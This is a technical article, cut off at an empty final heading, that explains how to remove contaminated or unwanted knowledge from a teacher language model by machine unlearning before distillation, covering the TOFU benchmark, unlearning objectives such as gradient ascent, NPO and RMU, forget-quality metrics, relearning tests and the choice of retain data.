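# Decontaminating a teacher language model with machine unlearning before distillation

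## What it means to decontaminate a teacher

Knowledge distillation trains one language model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that keeps much of a large model's ability. The student also learns to imitate the teacher's unwanted behavior. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) found that when a teacher has trained on the questions of a benchmark, a standard test for comparing models, its student can score better on that benchmark without ever training on the questions itself. A student could likewise pick up private details about a person or knowledge that would help someone build a weapon.

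Decontaminating a teacher means removing such material from the trained model before distilling it. In most of the literature, "decontamination" instead means cleaning training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), the technical report on a family of open models, describes a typical case. The developers searched all their training text for runs of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) that also occur in benchmark questions, scored the overlaps and removed the documents that matched. The report acknowledges that this search misses paraphrased or translated questions. Filtering also can't fix a teacher that has already been trained, because deleting a document doesn't undo its effect on the model's numerical weights. The remedy is machine unlearning, further training meant to remove the effect of chosen examples without retraining the model from scratch.

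### How a student learns from a teacher

A language model assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next in a given text. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the example prompt "The capital of France is". The model computes a score for each token, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. It picks "Paris", appends it to the text and repeats the procedure, which this time yields a full stop. Ordinary training runs the model over existing text and adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually comes next. It does this by lowering the loss, which at each position is minus the logarithm of that probability.

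Logit distillation replaces the one right token with the teacher's whole distribution. He, Yen and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall*, give the standard loss as the forward Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which at each position is

KL(teacher ‖ student) = Σ p_teacher × log(p_teacher / p_student)

where the sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary. Here is the calculation for an imaginary vocabulary of three tokens, with natural logarithms:

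| Next token | p_teacher | p_student | Contribution to the loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.236 |
| Lyon | 0.20 | 0.25 | −0.045 |
| a | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.092 |
| Sum | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.099 |

The sum is never negative, though single terms can be, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Because each term is weighted by the teacher's probability, the loss is largest when the student gives a low probability to a token that the teacher considers likely. If the student gave "Paris" a probability of 0.01, that term alone would be 2.97. Developers often combine this loss with the ordinary next-token loss, and they may flatten both distributions with a setting called temperature so that less likely tokens count for more.

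In sequence distillation, the student trains on text the teacher writes. If the teacher writes "Paris", the text doesn't show that it gave "Lyon" a probability of 0.20. Repeated sampling recovers this information. In a thousand draws from the same prompt, "Lyon" appears about two hundred times, and a student trained on all of them moves towards the same 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10. This is why *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) treats training on sampled teacher text as a Monte Carlo approximation (an estimate from random draws) of forward-KL matching. The estimate is rough with only one answer per prompt. If the teacher always writes its most probable token, the student never sees the alternatives.

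The difference between logit and sequence distillation matters when a teacher retains traces of what it was meant to forget. Such a teacher might never write out a forgotten fact but still give it a higher probability than a clean model would. Logit distillation exposes the student to that excess probability at every position, while sequence distillation exposes the student to it only to the extent that it changes the text the teacher generates.

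### Plant, unlearn, distil

Unlearning needs a forget set, which holds examples of the knowledge or ability the developer wants to remove, and a retain set, which holds examples of what the model must still do well afterwards. Many methods give each set its own term in the loss. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) write the total as L_forget + λ L_retain in *SoK*, a survey of the field. In the simplest version, the first term lowers the probability of the answers in the forget set, the second keeps up performance on the retain set, and λ sets the balance. Without the retain term, lowering those probabilities can ruin the model's general ability.

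The third ingredient, used for measurement, is a clean reference model, which is comparable to the teacher but was never trained on the forget set. Some papers call it the oracle. It shows what the teacher would have been like without the contamination.

An experiment on decontamination then has three steps:

1. Plant. Fine-tune a model (that is, train it further) on the forget set together with the retain set. The result is a contaminated teacher.
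2. Unlearn. Apply an unlearning method to the contaminated teacher, with retain data to protect its other abilities. The result is a decontaminated teacher.
3. Distil. Train a student on the decontaminated teacher's outputs, and test the student for both the forgotten and the retained material.

One reason to contaminate a model on purpose before cleaning it is that the experimenter then knows exactly what went in. Nobody can list every web page from which a large model picked up a given fact, so nobody can be sure that a forget set covers them all. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, avoided this problem by inventing authors and fine-tuning models on their biographies, which made the fine-tuning data "the exact and only source" of the facts.

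Planting also makes it practical to train a clean reference model. The experimenter takes the same starting model and repeats the fine-tuning without the forget set. If the model had been contaminated in pretraining (the long first phase of training on general text), a clean reference would require a second pretraining run. The experimenter can then compare more than test scores. In *Uncertainty-based Debiasing and Unlearning for Decontamination*, Sun, Zhan and Gales (2026) planted half of a multiple-choice benchmark in models with three billion weights and trained the reference models on the other half. They then compared, question by question, the probabilities that the decontaminated and reference models gave to the answers. They argue that comparing accuracy alone is not enough, because two models can have the same accuracy but answer different questions correctly.

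Planted knowledge seems easier to remove than knowledge a model acquires in pretraining, so good results on it may not carry over to pretrained knowledge. In *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared the two in models that handle images and text. They unlearned real landmarks that the models already knew and fictitious landmarks that they had added by fine-tuning. Performance on the fictitious landmarks dropped sharply within the first pass over the data, while performance on the real ones declined much more slowly. This is partly because planted knowledge always has a perfect solution, which is to restore the weights from before the planting. No such earlier state is available for pretrained knowledge, and Chew and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, a model can't forget it without losing some other knowledge.

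### Two goals under one word

Researchers use "unlearning" for at least two different aims, and a teacher can meet one and miss the other.

The older aim of unlearning is to produce a model approximately indistinguishable from one retrained from scratch without the data to be removed, called the forget set. Because training involves chance, the strict version compares the distributions of models that the two procedures produce, and the distance between them must stay below some tolerance. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) argue in *Position* that "unlearning" should mean only this. On this definition, a lower score on the forget set is not always better. A model that never trained on a set of four-option test questions will still get about a quarter of them right by guessing, and more if it knows the subject. A teacher that gets none of them right after unlearning has learned to avoid the right answers,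 so it has kept some trace of which ones they are.

The other aim is to remove an ability so that nobody can easily bring it back. This suits dangerous knowledge, which someone might later use the model to exploit. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) defines success as high performance on the retained abilities and low performance on the forgotten one, even after someone tries hard to draw it out. The forget set here is a sample of the ability, such as a set of multiplication and division problems, and need not list the training documents that taught it.

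Yoon and colleagues give an example of how a model can appear to forget data but keep the benefit. A developer trains a model on worked mathematical solutions without permission and must later make the model unlearn them. Afterwards the model fails on those particular problems but still solves hard problems of the same kind, which it could not have done without the solutions, so the data still influences it. A model can also match a clean model's outputs almost perfectly and still fail at the second aim, because the ability remains in the weights, where a little training can recover it, as Lee and colleagues found.

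That condition is called suppression, a change in a model's outputs that leaves the underlying ability in its weights. A model trained to reply "I don't know" to questions about a person may be in this state. Experimenters usually detect suppression with a relearning test, in which they fine-tune the model on forget data and measure how fast the ability returns. *Spectral Unlearning* (2026), for example, has models unlearn a tenth of a dataset, retrains them on a tenth of that portion, and measures how much of an answer's opening a model needs to reproduce the rest. Any model can learn from forget data, so the speed means little without a clean reference model given the same training. If the unlearned model recovers much faster, unlearning left some of the ability in place. This control is needed even when the fine-tuning data look unrelated, because *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning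 Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on TOFU's retain data alone may teach a model something about a forget set it has never trained on.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, made the test stricter by using facts that do not help one to guess each other. They unlearned all of the facts, fine-tuned the model on four fifths of them and tested it on the remaining fifth. Any knowledge recovered on that fifth must already have been in the weights, since the fine-tuning could not have taught it. By their definition of full removal, the weights after unlearning should be the same, apart from the randomness of training, as if the World Health Organization had been founded in 1949 instead of 1948. For facts from pretraining, the unlearned models regained at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached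 after the same fine-tuning. For invented birthdays that the experimenters had planted, the figure was below 35% with two of the three unlearning methods, but it stayed high with the third. This is only one planted dataset, but the result is consistent with the one for the landmarks.

### The models a full test compares

A full test needs three teachers and a student of each, six models in all.

| Teacher | How the experimenter makes it | What its student measures |
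| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | Fine-tunes the starting model on the retain set only | The effect of distillation by itself |
| Contaminated | Fine-tunes the same starting model on the retain and forget sets | How much forget-set material gets through with no remedy |
| Decontaminated | Applies unlearning to the contaminated teacher | How much still gets through after the remedy |

A student taught by a clean teacher shows how much of a score gain occurs without contamination, though an experimenter might be tempted to leave it out. Mansurov and colleagues trained a small student only on number sequences written by a teacher that had trained on GPQA, a benchmark of hard science questions. The student's score rose from 26.26% to 29.80%. With a clean teacher, it rose to 28.28%, so more than half of the apparent leak had nothing to do with contamination. The remaining 1.52 points equal three questions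 on the 198-question test.

All three students should start from the same weights, which should not have been trained on the forget set. Random weights are the surest choice. If unlearning succeeded, the decontaminated teacher resembles the clean teacher on both the forget set and the retain set. Their students also resemble each other, including in a relearning test, if the unlearning persists through distillation.

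No paper appears to fine-tune a forget set into a teacher, unlearn it and then distil the result. Sun and colleagues add unwanted material to a model and unlearn it, but don't train a student. Mansurov and colleagues add unwanted material to a teacher and distil it without unlearning first. Lee and colleagues come closest. They unlearn a teacher, distil it into a fresh student and include a clean model for comparison, but their teacher learned the unwanted material during pretraining, mixed in with everything else.

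## Planting facts on purpose and unlearning them: the fictitious authors of TOFU

Researchers already have a standard experiment for the first two steps, planting facts and unlearning them. Maini and colleagues introduced it in January 2024 as TOFU, short for Task of Fictitious Unlearning. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls it "the de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models. TOFU ends with the unlearned model and doesn't train a student, so its results show how well a developer can clean a teacher but not what distillation would pass on.

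### Two hundred invented authors

TOFU describes 200 writers who don't exist, with 20 questions and answers about each, 4,000 pairs in all. GPT-4 wrote the pairs from prompts that fixed each author's birthplace, gender, year of birth, genre and parents' occupations, and that supplied keywords from real book titles. Maini and colleagues chose such detailed prompts after a trial with 50 authors and a looser prompt. In that trial GPT-4 put most births between 1970 and 1980, often in August, and filled the book titles with words like "echoes", "shadows" and "whispers". A model could guess answers that follow such patterns without training on them.

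TOFU planted the facts by fine-tuning two models, Llama-2-7B and the smaller Phi-1.5, on all 4,000 question-answer pairs. Training ran for five epochs (passes over the data), with the loss computed only on the answers. The paper checked whether the models had learned the facts using ROUGE-L recall, which measures how much of the correct answer's wording appears in the model's answer in the same order. Recall rose from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama and from 0.44 to 0.87 for Phi. The starting scores were well above zero, probably because answers repeat the author's name and other words from the question, so a model can match some of the wording without knowing the fact.

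The forget set contains 2, 10 or 20 authors (1%, 5% or 10% of the total), with 40, 200 or 400 questions respectively. The remaining authors form the retain set. TOFU provides this set, but a developer with a real model would have to find one. For each split, Maini and colleagues also fine-tuned the original model on the retain set alone. They call this clean reference model the retain model.

The original model, before any fine-tuning, would make a worse reference, because fine-tuning has side effects. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) reports that when a model trains on new individuals, its knowledge of the individuals from pretraining collapses within the first few hundred steps, before it has learned much about the new ones. Mixing in data about the old individuals only partly prevents this. A clean reference model given nearly the same fine-tuning as the contaminated one should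 show similar damage, so the difference between them is mostly the effect of the forget set.

### Measuring the distance from a clean model

TOFU scores an unlearned model on how closely it resembles the clean model on the forget set (forget quality) and how well it performs on everything else (model utility).

Forget quality starts from a number called the truth ratio. For each question, GPT-4 supplied a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers in the same format. One question asks which genre the invented author Carmen Montenegro mostly writes in. The paraphrased answer gives historical fiction, and a wrong one gives romance. The ratio is

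truth ratio = average of P(wrong answer | question)^(1/length) ÷ P(paraphrased right answer | question)^(1/length)

where length is the number of tokens in the answer. The exponent turns the probability of a whole answer into an average per token, so that long answers don't score lower merely for being long. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase because fine-tuning inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training data.

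Suppose a contaminated model gives the right answer an average probability of 0.8 per token and the wrong answers 0.2, so its truth ratio is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A clean model, which was never trained on facts about the author, might give both 0.3, for a ratio of 1. A model that has learned to avoid the right answer might give it 0.02 and the wrong answers 0.2, for a ratio of 10. Ratios of 0.25 and 10 both show that the model was once trained on the answer.

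The experimenter computes the truth ratio for every forget question, once with the unlearned model and once with the clean one, and compares the two sets of values with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. The test plots, for each model, the fraction F(x) of questions whose truth ratio is at most x, and takes the largest vertical gap between the curves:

D = max over x of |F_unlearned(x) − F_clean(x)|

Forget quality is the p-value of this test, roughly the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if both sets of values came from the same distribution. A high p-value means the test detects no clear difference between the models. Forget quality was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ for the contaminated Llama model on the 10% forget set. For pairs of clean models trained on different retain sets, it was between 0.77 and 0.99 on forget data that neither had seen. Researchers usually count anything above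 0.05 as meaningful forgetting.

That threshold is much easier to pass with a small forget set. The test rejects at the 5% level when D exceeds 1.36 × √((n + m)/(n × m)), where n and m are the numbers of questions for the two models. With 400 questions per model, D has to stay below about 0.10 to pass, but with the 40 questions of the 1% task it can be as large as 0.30. An unlearned model can therefore differ considerably from a clean one on the 1% task and still pass, and p-values from the three tasks are not comparable.

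A model that produces gibberish can also pass. It gives similarly tiny probabilities to right and wrong answers, so its truth ratios may look like those of a model that was never trained on the authors. Model utility detects this failure. It uses three measures on each of three groups of questions. The measures are the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L recall, and one minus the truth ratio (with negative values set to zero), and the groups cover the retain set, real authors, and facts about the world. Utility is the harmonic mean of the nine results, so one very low result reduces it far more than it would reduce an ordinary average. If eight results were 0.9 and the ninth 0.05, the ordinary average would be 0.81 and the harmonic mean 0.31.

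In *OpenUnlearning*, Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) tested how reliable such measures are. They trained 30 models on the forget facts in various wordings and 30 on similar data without the facts, then measured how often each metric ranked a model with the knowledge above one without it. A slightly rearranged truth ratio did so 95% of the time, the best of twelve metrics, and ROUGE did so 79% of the time. The truth ratio scored only 0.43 in a relearning test, where a score of 1 means that models which looked unlearned regained the facts no faster than a clean model. It is much better at detecting knowledge that shows in a model's outputs than at detecting suppressed knowledge.

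### Five unlearning objectives

Most unlearning methods are ordinary training with a different loss. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the model gives to the answer in the dataset. L_forget and L_retain are the usual loss, the average of −log p, computed on the forget set and the retain set respectively. Training lowers the value of each method's formula.

**Gradient ascent** reverses the sign of the usual loss on the forget set:

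L = −L_forget = average over the forget set of log p

Each step makes the planted answers less likely. The formula doesn't specify what the model should output instead, and it contains nothing to protect the model's other knowledge.

**Gradient difference (GradDiff)** adds that protection:

L = −L_forget + L_retain

Training pushes the model away from the forget answers and towards the retain answers at the same time. Maini and colleagues draw one retain example at random for each forget example, because they require the compute needed for unlearning to grow only with the size of the forget set.

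**Maximum entropy (MaxEnt)** gives the model a definite target on the forget set, which is to treat every token as equally likely:

L = average over the forget set of KL(p_model ‖ uniform) + L_retain

With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a uniform distribution gives each token a probability of about 0.00003. The first term reaches its minimum of zero when the model's predictions match that distribution. But a clean model, which never trained on the forget set, would still put most of its probability on place names when asked where an unfamiliar author was born. So the closer MaxEnt brings a model's predictions to uniform, the easier it is to tell that model from a clean one.

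**Representation misdirection (RMU)** works inside the model. At each token, every layer computes a long list of numbers, its activations, and passes them to the next layer. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a loss that acts on the activations h at one chosen layer:

L = average over the forget set of ‖h − c·u‖² + average over the retain set of ‖h − h_original‖²

Here u is a random direction, fixed in advance, and c sets how far training pushes the activations along it. Activations on forget text all move towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive little usable information, while activations on retain text stay where they were. In Dorna and colleagues' version, training changes only three neighbouring layers.

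**Negative preference optimization (NPO)** comes from a kind of training in which a model sees pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, kept only the rejected half and put the forget answers there:

L = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + (p / p_ref)^β)

Here p_ref is the probability that the contaminated model gave the answer before unlearning, and β is a positive setting. As p falls far below p_ref, the loss levels off toward zero. Developers usually add L_retain to this loss too.

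GradDiff, MaxEnt and RMU are the methods that Lee and colleagues used to make the teachers they distilled.

### Why gradient ascent has no floor

The table follows a single-token forget answer during unlearning. The contaminated model gives this token a probability of 0.9. The push is the size of the gradient on the token's logit, which is 1 − p for gradient ascent. NPO's gradient is this push multiplied by a weight, 2p^β / (p^β + p_ref^β).

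| Probability of the answer | Gradient ascent loss (log p) | Gradient ascent push | NPO loss, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 1 | NPO weight, β = 0.1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | −0.105 | 0.10 | 1.386 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | −4.605 | 0.99 | 0.022 | 0.022 | 0.78 |
| 0.0001 | −9.210 | 0.9999 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.57 |

At a probability of 0.01, the model hardly ever gives the answer. A further fall to 0.0001 makes almost no practical difference, but it lowers the gradient ascent loss by 4.6, slightly more than the fall from 0.9 to 0.01 did. Each further hundredfold fall lowers the loss by another 4.6, without limit, because the logarithm has no lowest value as the probability approaches zero. The push to lower the probability also grows as the answer disappears, so training keeps changing the weights at nearly full strength, and the model's other knowledge depends on those same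 weights. A retain term counteracts some of this, but the forget term still has no lower bound.

With β = 1, NPO's weight has dropped to about 1/45 by the time the probability reaches 0.01, so training on that answer nearly stops. The table shows a much smaller drop with β = 0.1, but the weight can fall further for real answers because they have many tokens, and p is the product of the token probabilities. If each token of a 30-token answer falls from 0.99 to 0.5, p falls by a factor of about 800 million, and the weight with β = 0.1 falls to 0.23. As β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent.

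Zhang and colleagues proved for logistic regression, a much simpler model, that gradient ascent moves the weights away from their starting point in proportion to the number of training steps, while under NPO the distance grows only with the logarithm of that number. Their results with Llama-2-7B fit this. On TOFU's 1% task, gradient ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth step, after which both forget quality and utility fell steeply. NPO reached a plateau and stayed there. Anyone who uses gradient ascent therefore has to stop at the right moment, which is hard to identify without a clean model for comparison. However, *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) reports that gradient ascent removes the targeted data more strongly than NPO does.

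### From the first results to those of 2026

Maini and colleagues tried four methods, and none worked. The methods were gradient ascent; GradDiff; a variant of GradDiff whose retain term is a KL divergence that holds the model to its earlier predictions on retain data; and training the model to answer forget questions with phrases such as "I'm not sure". On the 1% task the models kept their utility, but forget quality never rose above 0.01 for Llama or 0.001 for Phi, and doubling the training to ten epochs didn't lift the Phi models above the 0.05 threshold. On the larger forget sets, some models reached a high forget quality only after they had become useless. Asked about an author's future plans, one replied, "With a successful Marais Marauders series behind running running running". The damage was worst on knowledge closest to the forget set. When GradDiff unlearned 5% of the authors,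 performance fell sharply on the retained fictitious authors, less on real authors, and hardly at all on general facts.

Scores on forget quality, TOFU's own measure, rose quickly. By April 2024 Zhang and colleagues had near-perfect forget quality on the 1% task. On the 10% task, NPO with a retain term was the only method they tested that scored above 0.05 on forget quality and kept most of the model's utility. With more weight on the retain term, they unlearned 50% and even 90% of the authors with forget quality above 0.05 and utility above 0.55. The retain term also improved forgetting, up to a point. They suggest that it preserves the form of an answer while the NPO term removes the facts, so the model gives fluent wrong answers, much as a clean model would. Two months later, *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1% task.

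Later comparisons use more measures, and the choice of measure can reverse the ranking of methods. Dorna and colleagues compared eight methods on the 10% task in a Llama model with one billion weights, trying 27 settings for each. Their forgetting score rises as the model shows less knowledge of the forget set. Their privacy score is based on membership inference, which uses a model's confidence to guess whether it was trained on a given text. The privacy score equals 1 when the result matches that for the clean model. They combined the scores with a harmonic mean, once with the privacy score and once without it.

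| Model | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | All three combined | Without privacy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean reference | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 |

The clean model's 0.47 follows from its forgetting and utility scores. SimNPO, a variant of NPO that drops the reference model and adjusts for answer length, comes first when the ranking includes privacy, and GradDiff comes last. Without privacy, GradDiff comes first and the clean model, which is the ideal result, would rank below six of the eight methods, so that ranking is no use for finding a teacher that resembles a clean one. GradDiff's 0.97 means that the model avoids the right answers far more than a model that never learned them.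 This might be acceptable in a model that only has to lose a dangerous ability, but with logit distillation the student would train on those abnormal probabilities.

Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings based only on forgetting and utility, because a developer normally has no clean model to tune against. This favors settings that forget too much and may account for some of the low privacy scores. A developer cleaning a real teacher would face the same problem.

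*SEPS* (Jeung, Yoon and No, 2025) found that MaxEnt with a retain term did best among ten methods on a scale that simply rewards more forgetting. Forgetting stayed near 0.97 on all three TOFU tasks, with utility between 0.68 and 0.72. With NPO, utility fell from 0.72 on the 1% task to 0.45 on the 10% task. But when a prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with one about a retained author, the MaxEnt models did almost as badly on the retained author as on the forgotten one. The difference between the two scores was below 0.04, where 1 would be perfect separation. If the text used for distillation mixes forgotten and retained subjects, the student will probably learn to imitate this failure too.

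The most recent results come from *SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026), whose method of the same name needs no retain set. It runs the contaminated model over each forget text and selects the tokens with the lowest predicted probabilities, which tend to be names, dates and other specifics. It removes each of these tokens from the model's predicted distribution at that position and leaves the distributions at all other positions unchanged. The model is then trained to match its own edited predictions, so the unlearning is itself a form of distillation. On TOFU, SHRED reduced the average probability of the forgotten answers to 0.055, with a utility of 0.637, compared with 0.000 and 0.625 for GradDiff and 0.294 and 0.557 for NPO. SHRED still scored −38.6 on a membership test where zero matches the clean model and negative values mean that traces remain.

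SimNPO ranked first in Dorna and colleagues' comparison, but in Hu and colleagues' runs, the answers it was supposed to remove still had an average probability of 0.663. With RMU, the average was 0.823. Both groups used the same software framework, so the settings and the choice of metric probably explain much of the discrepancy. Chew and colleagues found that changing the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, could reverse a ranking. RMU clearly beat the KL method from the original TOFU study at one rate, but the KL method won by a wide margin at a rate five times higher. A claim that one objective is better than another means little unless the researchers tuned each separately.

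Averages over the forget set can also hide facts that survive. *Can Agents Truly Forget?* (2026) breaks down the results by type of question. After NPO, the score of one model, Qwen3-8B, fell from 51.0% to 1.7% on questions about names and from 52.6% to 3.8% on genre, but it was still 31.0% on parents and family and 28.5% on birth and origin. Some of the remaining score may come from guessing, since a name often suggests a country. A clean model's scores on the same questions would show how much.

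The methods fall further short on MUSE, a successor to TOFU that plants real news articles and books by fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues measured knowledge of the books to forget and of the books to keep. A clean model scored 0.289 on the first and 0.745 on the second. SHRED scored 0.237 and 0.519, and SimNPO 0.298 and 0.512. Both methods removed about as much knowledge of the books to forget as they should have, but they left the model with about 30% less knowledge of the books to keep than the clean model had, and a student can't recover that knowledge from the teacher's outputs.

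### What a planted fact leaves out

TOFU closely resembles the case of a company that fine-tunes a model on private records and must later remove some of them. Its planted facts are less like knowledge a model picks up during pretraining.

An invented author has few connections to anything else, whereas most real facts follow from other facts. If a model forgets that Anna is Ben's aunt but retains the facts that Carl is Ben's father and Anna is Carl's sister, it can still deduce the answer. *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2024) tested four unlearning methods on 55 such facts in four models. To forget one of these facts properly, a model must also forget enough of the supporting facts to block the deduction. No method removed at least 80% of the facts it needed to remove while keeping accuracy on the other facts at 80% or more. Accuracy fell more on family relationships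 than on biographical facts, presumably because family relationships are more closely connected to the fact being unlearned.

Planted facts are also the last thing the model learned. Deeb and Roger found that invented birthdays mostly stayed forgotten after two of three unlearning methods, and they suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse. After the third method, RMU, much of the knowledge came back. This would make sense if RMU garbles the activations at one layer and leaves the stored facts largely in place.

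Chew and colleagues offer the most direct comparison. Besides the real and fictitious landmarks, they compared real faces with invented people, again with the same settings for both, and the planted knowledge collapsed sooner in each of the two models they tested. Their proof puts a lower bound on the damage. If the score on the target has to fall by γ, the score on other concepts falls by at least

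μγ² / (2K²) − ε₀γ / K

where μ, K and ε₀ are constants that depend on the model. The first term grows with the square of γ, so deeper forgetting costs disproportionately more. This holds only under their assumptions, but their measurements on real knowledge also show a high price. GradDiff had the best balance of nine methods in one model, LLaVA-1.5-7B. On new images, it cut multiple-choice accuracy on the concepts to forget from 74.9% to 4.3%, and accuracy on the concepts to keep fell from 72.3% to 48.5%. NPO, so successful on TOFU, came last.

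These models handled both images and text, and forgetting is harder to generalize when the same landmark can appear from many angles. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied Deeb and Roger's test to a text-only model, using hazardous cybersecurity knowledge from pretraining. RMU lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 28.7%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, but fine-tuning on the other four fifths of the forget set raised it back to 54.6%. They attribute this recovery to unlearning mainly changing a model's activations along the directions in which they vary most. Relearning often undoes more than 90% of that change. When they combined a different unlearning loss with two techniques that steer training away from those directions, accuracy after relearning was only 31.6%. Knowledge from pretraining is therefore harder to remove than TOFU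 results suggest, but recent methods have narrowed the gap.

Some evidence points to a smaller difference. *Concept Unlearning in Large Language Models via Self-Constructed Knowledge Triplets* (2025) applies one method to facts from pretraining and to 20 TOFU authors that the experimenters had planted, and reports effective removal in both cases. The evaluation covers the model's answers and general abilities, which can be the same whether the facts were suppressed or removed.

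An experimenter can also plant the facts during pretraining. *Hubble* (2025) presents a set of models, the largest with eight billion weights and 500 billion tokens of training text. One version was trained on text with inserted biographies and book passages, and a standard version, trained without them, serves as the clean reference.

Hu and colleagues ran their methods on both TOFU and Hubble, so the results can be roughly compared. Before unlearning, the Hubble model reproduced the inserted biographies perfectly, with an overlap score of 1.000, against 0.119 for the clean model. GradDiff, which had reduced the probability of TOFU's answers to zero, lowered the overlap only to 0.988, and NPO lowered it to 0.964. The two benchmarks use different models and metrics, so the time of planting may not fully explain the difference in results. SHRED lowered the overlap to 0.113, close to the clean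 model's level, and left general knowledge at 0.512, against the clean model's 0.515.

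## Choosing the forget and retain data

A developer cleaning a real teacher has to choose both the forget set and the retain set. A poor forget set leaves unwanted material in the teacher, and a poor retain set lets unlearning damage abilities the teacher should keep.

### What the retain term protects

Most unlearning methods minimize L_forget + λ L_retain. Consider what one training step does to some other text q that belongs to neither set. Let g_q be the gradient of the loss on q, and g_f and g_r the gradients of the forget and retain terms. For a small step of size η,

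change in loss on q ≈ −η (g_q · g_f + λ g_q · g_r)

If q resembles the forget texts, g_q · g_f is usually negative, so the loss on q rises. The retain term offsets this only if g_q · g_r is positive, meaning that training on the retain set also improves predictions on q. Suppose g_q · g_f is −4. If g_q · g_r is 1, the loss on q rises by 3η with λ = 1 and stays level with λ = 4. If g_q · g_r is 0, it rises by 4η for any λ. Raising λ therefore can't protect knowledge that training on the retain set doesn't improve. Too large a λ also hinders forgetting, because retain texts that resemble the forget set make the forgotten answers more likely again.

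For some pairs of forget and retain data, no setting works well for both. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) derives a hardness score from the similarity between the two sets. A developer can compute this score before unlearning. When the score is above a certain threshold, any small update that improves forgetting also reduces performance on the retain data. In the extreme case, the two sets are identical.

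### Which retained examples suffer

*Forgetting Has Neighbors* (Dolgova and Stich, 2026) measures this damage example by example, comparing each unlearned classifier with a reference model retrained without the deleted images. All its experiments use image classifiers, not language models.

For gradient ascent in linear regression they derive the damage exactly. Each step multiplies the prediction error on the deleted point x_f by a constant greater than one. The error on a retained point x_q changes only in proportion to its overlap with x_f. Compared with retraining, the extra squared error is about

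⟨x_q, x_f⟩² × c × σ²

where σ² is the noise in the data and c depends on x_f and on the size and number of steps, but not on x_q. A retained point with an overlap of 0.8 therefore suffers sixteen times as much as one with an overlap of 0.2.

Their main experiment uses CIFAR-100, a collection of small photos in 100 classes, and deletes half of the training photos of couches. The clean reference trained on the other half, so it still classifies 47.4% of the deleted photos correctly. The unlearned model should match that accuracy rather than drop to zero.

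| Accuracy (%) | All retained photos | Retained couches | Deleted couches | New couches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clean reference | 99.9 | 99.7 | 47.4 | 49.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 98.6 | 66.6 | 68.6 | 31.0 |
| Influence unlearning | 99.6 | 74.6 | 70.6 | 32.0 |
| Local Teacher Distillation | 99.4 | 97.4 | 53.4 | 43.0 |

After gradient ascent, the model no longer recognized a third of the retained couches, about the same share as for the deleted ones, even though its accuracy on all retained photos barely fell. Influence unlearning, which estimates how the deleted examples shaped the weights and subtracts that effect, did little better. When Dolgova and Stich used it to delete 90% of the couches, accuracy on the retained couches fell to 17.6%, against 98.8% for the clean reference, while accuracy on all retained photos was still 97.8%.

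Training on retain data may not preserve a model's behavior outside that data. Dolgova and Stich analyze a method that trains on random labels for the forget set and correct labels for the whole retain set. In a simplified model, the result agrees with the clean reference on every retained training example but can still disagree on new examples that partly resemble the forget set. Testing on the retain set would miss this problem. *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) reports that such tests overstate retention in language models too. To test a model that has unlearned the Challenger disaster, it includes new questions that share a word with the topic, such as one about the depth of the Challenger Deep in the Pacific Ocean.

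Local Teacher Distillation, Dolgova and Stich's own method, replaces the random labels with better targets. It averages the classifier's internal representations of the deleted photos and picks the 1,000 retained photos whose representations are closest in direction to that average. A small network trains on this support set, then makes predictions for the deleted photos, which it never trained on. During unlearning, the classifier is trained to match those predictions on the deleted photos, alongside ordinary training on the retain set.

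The quality of these targets depends on the support set. With the closest photos, the small network recognized 47.9% of the deleted couches, almost exactly the clean reference's figure. With 1,000 random photos it recognized 0.3%, presumably because a random thousand contains only about five couches. The final classifier then recognized 20.0% of the deleted couches, compared with 53.4% when the closest photos were used. Accuracy on the retained couches was about 97% either way, so the closest photos mainly prevented excessive forgetting. The support set can also be so small that it contains only couches, in which case the network predicts "couch" every time.

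### Neighbors in language models

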